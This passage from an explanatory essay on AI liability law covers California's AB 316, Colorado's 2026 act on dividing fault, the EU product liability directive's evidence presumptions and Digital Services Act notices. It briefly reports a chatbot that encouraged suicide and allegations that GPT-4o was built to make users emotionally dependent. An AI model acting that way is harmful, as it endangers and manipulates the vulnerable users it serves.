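According to most official analyses of the bill, the defence was largely theoretical. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found no sign that anyone had tried it in California and thought it unlikely to succeed. The California Assembly said that companies facing claims over AI had relied on other defences, such as free speech or the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

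The law firm Baker Botts agrees that the defence was "always legally questionable" and that courts would probably have rejected it. It also says some AI developers had tried the defence, but its only example is Air Canada, which used a customer service chatbot on its own website.

Supporters of the bill wanted to settle the question before anyone spent years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, argued that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so a victim who could sue only the AI would recover nothing. It compared the law to dog-bite cases, in which a negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog.

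The letter also offered evidence that companies might try to blame an AI. A researcher complained to Glimpse AI that its chatbot had encouraged suicide. According to the institute, the company declined to act because moderating such conversations would be "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts". If the account is accurate, Glimpse presented its own decision not to intervene as respect for the AI's views. But it made this argument to a critic outside court, where AB 316 does not apply.

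TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability, because companies could no longer argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they had designed the system carefully or that the user had made an error. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system worked. At that point, the bill contained only the prohibition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The amendment answered most of TechNet's objection, and the Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that it had ended the opposition.

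The Assembly had passed the earlier version by 70 votes to 1. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) lists the votes on the amended bill as 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly. The bill's modest scope may have made this agreement easier to reach. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make cases any easier for plaintiffs to prove, though the group would have liked California to go further.

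The two sides also expected different effects on the courts. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted fewer motions and appeals, because nobody could spend years arguing about the defence. The Senate's budget committee thought that removing a defence might encourage people to sue, at a cost of about $10,500 for each day in court. Both could be right if more people sue but their cases end sooner.

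No published ruling appears to have applied section 1714.46 by early December 2026. Plaintiffs can often avoid the issue by focusing on what people did, because a company accused of designing a product to behave in a certain way gains little by replying that the product acted alone. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a June 2026 complaint over a user's death, blamed "deliberate design choices" and alleged that OpenAI had built GPT-4o to keep users talking and make them emotionally dependent. No court has tested those allegations.

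The law may matter more as AI agents do more without supervision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected cases in which nobody could trace an AI's action to a human design choice. Even without a statute, jurors may not sympathize with companies in such cases. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may see an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

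### Colorado divides the fault

When an applicant suffers discrimination, the lender can blame the company that built the model, and the builder can blame the lender for using it badly. California lets both arguments go to the jury. A Colorado law on how to divide the fault will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. If such a decision breaks the state's discrimination law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. For example, the developer of a fraud-detection model would not be liable if a bank used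 it, against the instructions, to refuse mortgages.

The two companies cannot avoid this division by contract, because any clause that protects one of them from paying for its own discrimination is void. This rules out one form of Nissenbaum's "ownership without liability".

The act also says that using automated technology in one of these decisions does not excuse a company from any duty or liability under state or federal law. This rule is wider than California's prohibition because it covers every legal obligation, not only claims for harm, but narrower because it applies only to the listed kinds of decision. The act expressly excludes search, advertising and content moderation, so it would help a rejected borrower but not the woman who wrote post B.

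A borrower who gets an unfavourable decision must receive, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. She can then ask for the names of the system and its developer, correct wrong data, and request a human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the power to overrule the software and may not simply default to its answer. This requirement addresses the problem Elish described, in which an employee takes the blame for a system she cannot control.

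Colorado's stricter 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The 2026 act drops that duty, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The 2024 law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, and the governor signed the replacement in May (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

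Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties to give notice and explanations, and companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation first. A borrower can still sue under existing discrimination law, but she has to prove that the lender discriminated. The notice would identify the software the lender used and the kinds of data that went into it, but it wouldn't include how the lender treated other applicants, which she would need to know to show a pattern.

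### Europe's rules on evidence

Even if the injured pedestrian knows she should sue XYZ, she may be unable to prove what was wrong with its software. AB 316 gives her no new access to XYZ's records, so she depends on the ordinary American court rules that require the parties to exchange evidence.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes the rules of proof for claims over defective products. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, including software. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

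Suppose the crash happens in Europe, with software that XYZ released after that date. The pedestrian first gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a police report and a video. The court can then order XYZ to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test records, and to present it in a form she can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.

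The court presumes that the software was defective if XYZ withholds the records, if the software obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injuries if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

Another presumption covers complicated technology. If the pedestrian still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case after receiving the evidence, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely. XYZ can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The law firm CMS reports that many respondents to a public consultation considered the burden of proof an obstacle.

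In Moffatt's case, Rivers reached a similar result on his own initiative when he drew an inference against Air Canada from its missing evidence, whereas European claimants will be able to rely on a written rule.

The directive also limits the defences XYZ can use for a system that keeps learning. Judges must consider how a product's ability to learn after its release affects its safety. A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but XYZ can't do so if the defect came from software or updates still under its control.

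XYZ keeps one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. It can avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This is harder than showing that its own engineers were surprised. Member states may also restrict or exclude the defence under certain conditions.

The pedestrian would also be better protected against disputes between defendants. Suppose XYZ and the carmaker are equally at fault for a loss of €100,000 and the carmaker is bankrupt. Under the directive, she can collect the full amount from XYZ. Colorado's act creates no such joint liability, so a discrimination claimant there might receive only half, unless another law allowed the claimant to collect the rest.

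These protections apply only to claims by individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use solely for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. They would not cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets, a refused loan, a false statement about a publisher or the demotion of post B.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as setting common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof when an AI system causes damage. A rejected job applicant could have asked a court to order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system, and the court could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault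 had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Claimants whose harm falls outside the product directive therefore depend on each country's ordinary law and on rights such as the explanation that SCHUFA and other scoring companies may have to give. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warns that the company that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies may log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions, thresholds or later processing, and a court can't order them to disclose records that nobody kept.

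### Reasons for restricting a post

The Digital Services Act, the EU law under which the Commission fined X over its blue checkmark, gives users some evidence without a lawsuit. Article 17 applies when a platform removes or demotes a post, or restricts an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The platform must tell the user what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the content or to make the decision.

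This is close to what Suzor and colleagues recommended in 2019. A platform that told a page owner only that something was "malicious or misleading", as Facebook once did, would have trouble meeting the standard. Larger platforms must also offer an internal complaint procedure and may not let software alone decide the outcome. A platform can therefore say "Our system removed it" as part of its explanation, but it must still name its rule and involve a person in answering the complaint.

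How much this helps post B's author depends on why the post fell in the ranking. If the platform halved her scores because it thought she had broken a rule, it owes her a statement of reasons. If it lowered *w* for everybody, it owes her no individual explanation, because it has not restricted her post under any rule. A separate article requires platforms to describe in their terms the main factors that determine what users see, and that description might reveal that reshares now count for less.

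If the model misjudged a user's dialect or the reshare predictor broke down, the platform may not know she was affected, so it will probably not notify her. She also has no simple way to tell whether the platform didn't know or failed to send a notice it owed her.

| Law | Who has to answer | What evidence it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Any developer, modifier or user whom the plaintiff sues | None beyond the ordinary rules |
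| Colorado's 2026 act | The developer and deployer, according to their fault | A notice about the decision and the software's role |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | Disclosure by court order, and presumptions if proof is too difficult |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Reasons for each restriction, including any use of automation |

### Deployers that cannot see inside the system

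The complaint that AB 316 creates strict liability is weak now that the text preserves other defences. Companies that buy AI from others have a better objection because, as Baker Botts notes, a deployer cannot argue that the AI acted on its own even if it knew little about how the model worked. A small shop that licenses a chatbot may not be able to inspect the model or find out when the supplier changed it.

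But the shop chose the chatbot, and its customers know even less about the model than it does. The shop can also still blame the supplier, because California law lets defendants present evidence that others were at fault, but it needs records to do so. Baker Botts recommends keeping test results, monitoring logs and a history of model updates, and checking how contracts with suppliers divide the risk. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Colorado reduces the problem by requiring developers to give deployers instructions and tell them about known limitations and important updates.

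Developers object that they cannot control every use of a general-purpose model. Colorado's law addresses this objection by protecting them when a deployer ignores the intended use. California's law, AB 316, has no such exemption, but a developer can present the deployer's misuse as evidence of the deployer's fault. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued that AB 316 was premature and would stifle innovation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that it was unclear why, and that opponents had not explained how an injured person would get compensation if companies could blame their tools.

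### Behaviour outside the courtroom

AB 316 restricts what a defendant may argue in a lawsuit. An employee does not violate it by telling a customer that "the algorithm" set her credit limit, and neither does a spokesperson by calling a failure a glitch. If a customer believes such an explanation and never sues, the law has no effect.

The statutes also cannot show whether companies will test their systems more carefully. The Children's Advocacy Institute expects them to, because companies now know they will have to answer for the harm their systems cause. That is plausible, but a company whose lawyers already expected the defence to fail had the same reason to be careful before 2026. Researchers could compare companies' testing and incident rates before and after the law, or between California and states without one. The comparison between states may reveal little, because many AI companies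 sell the same product everywhere.

Counting court rulings will not settle the question either. If no defendant raises the forbidden argument in the next few years, the law may have deterred them, or they may never have planned to use it.
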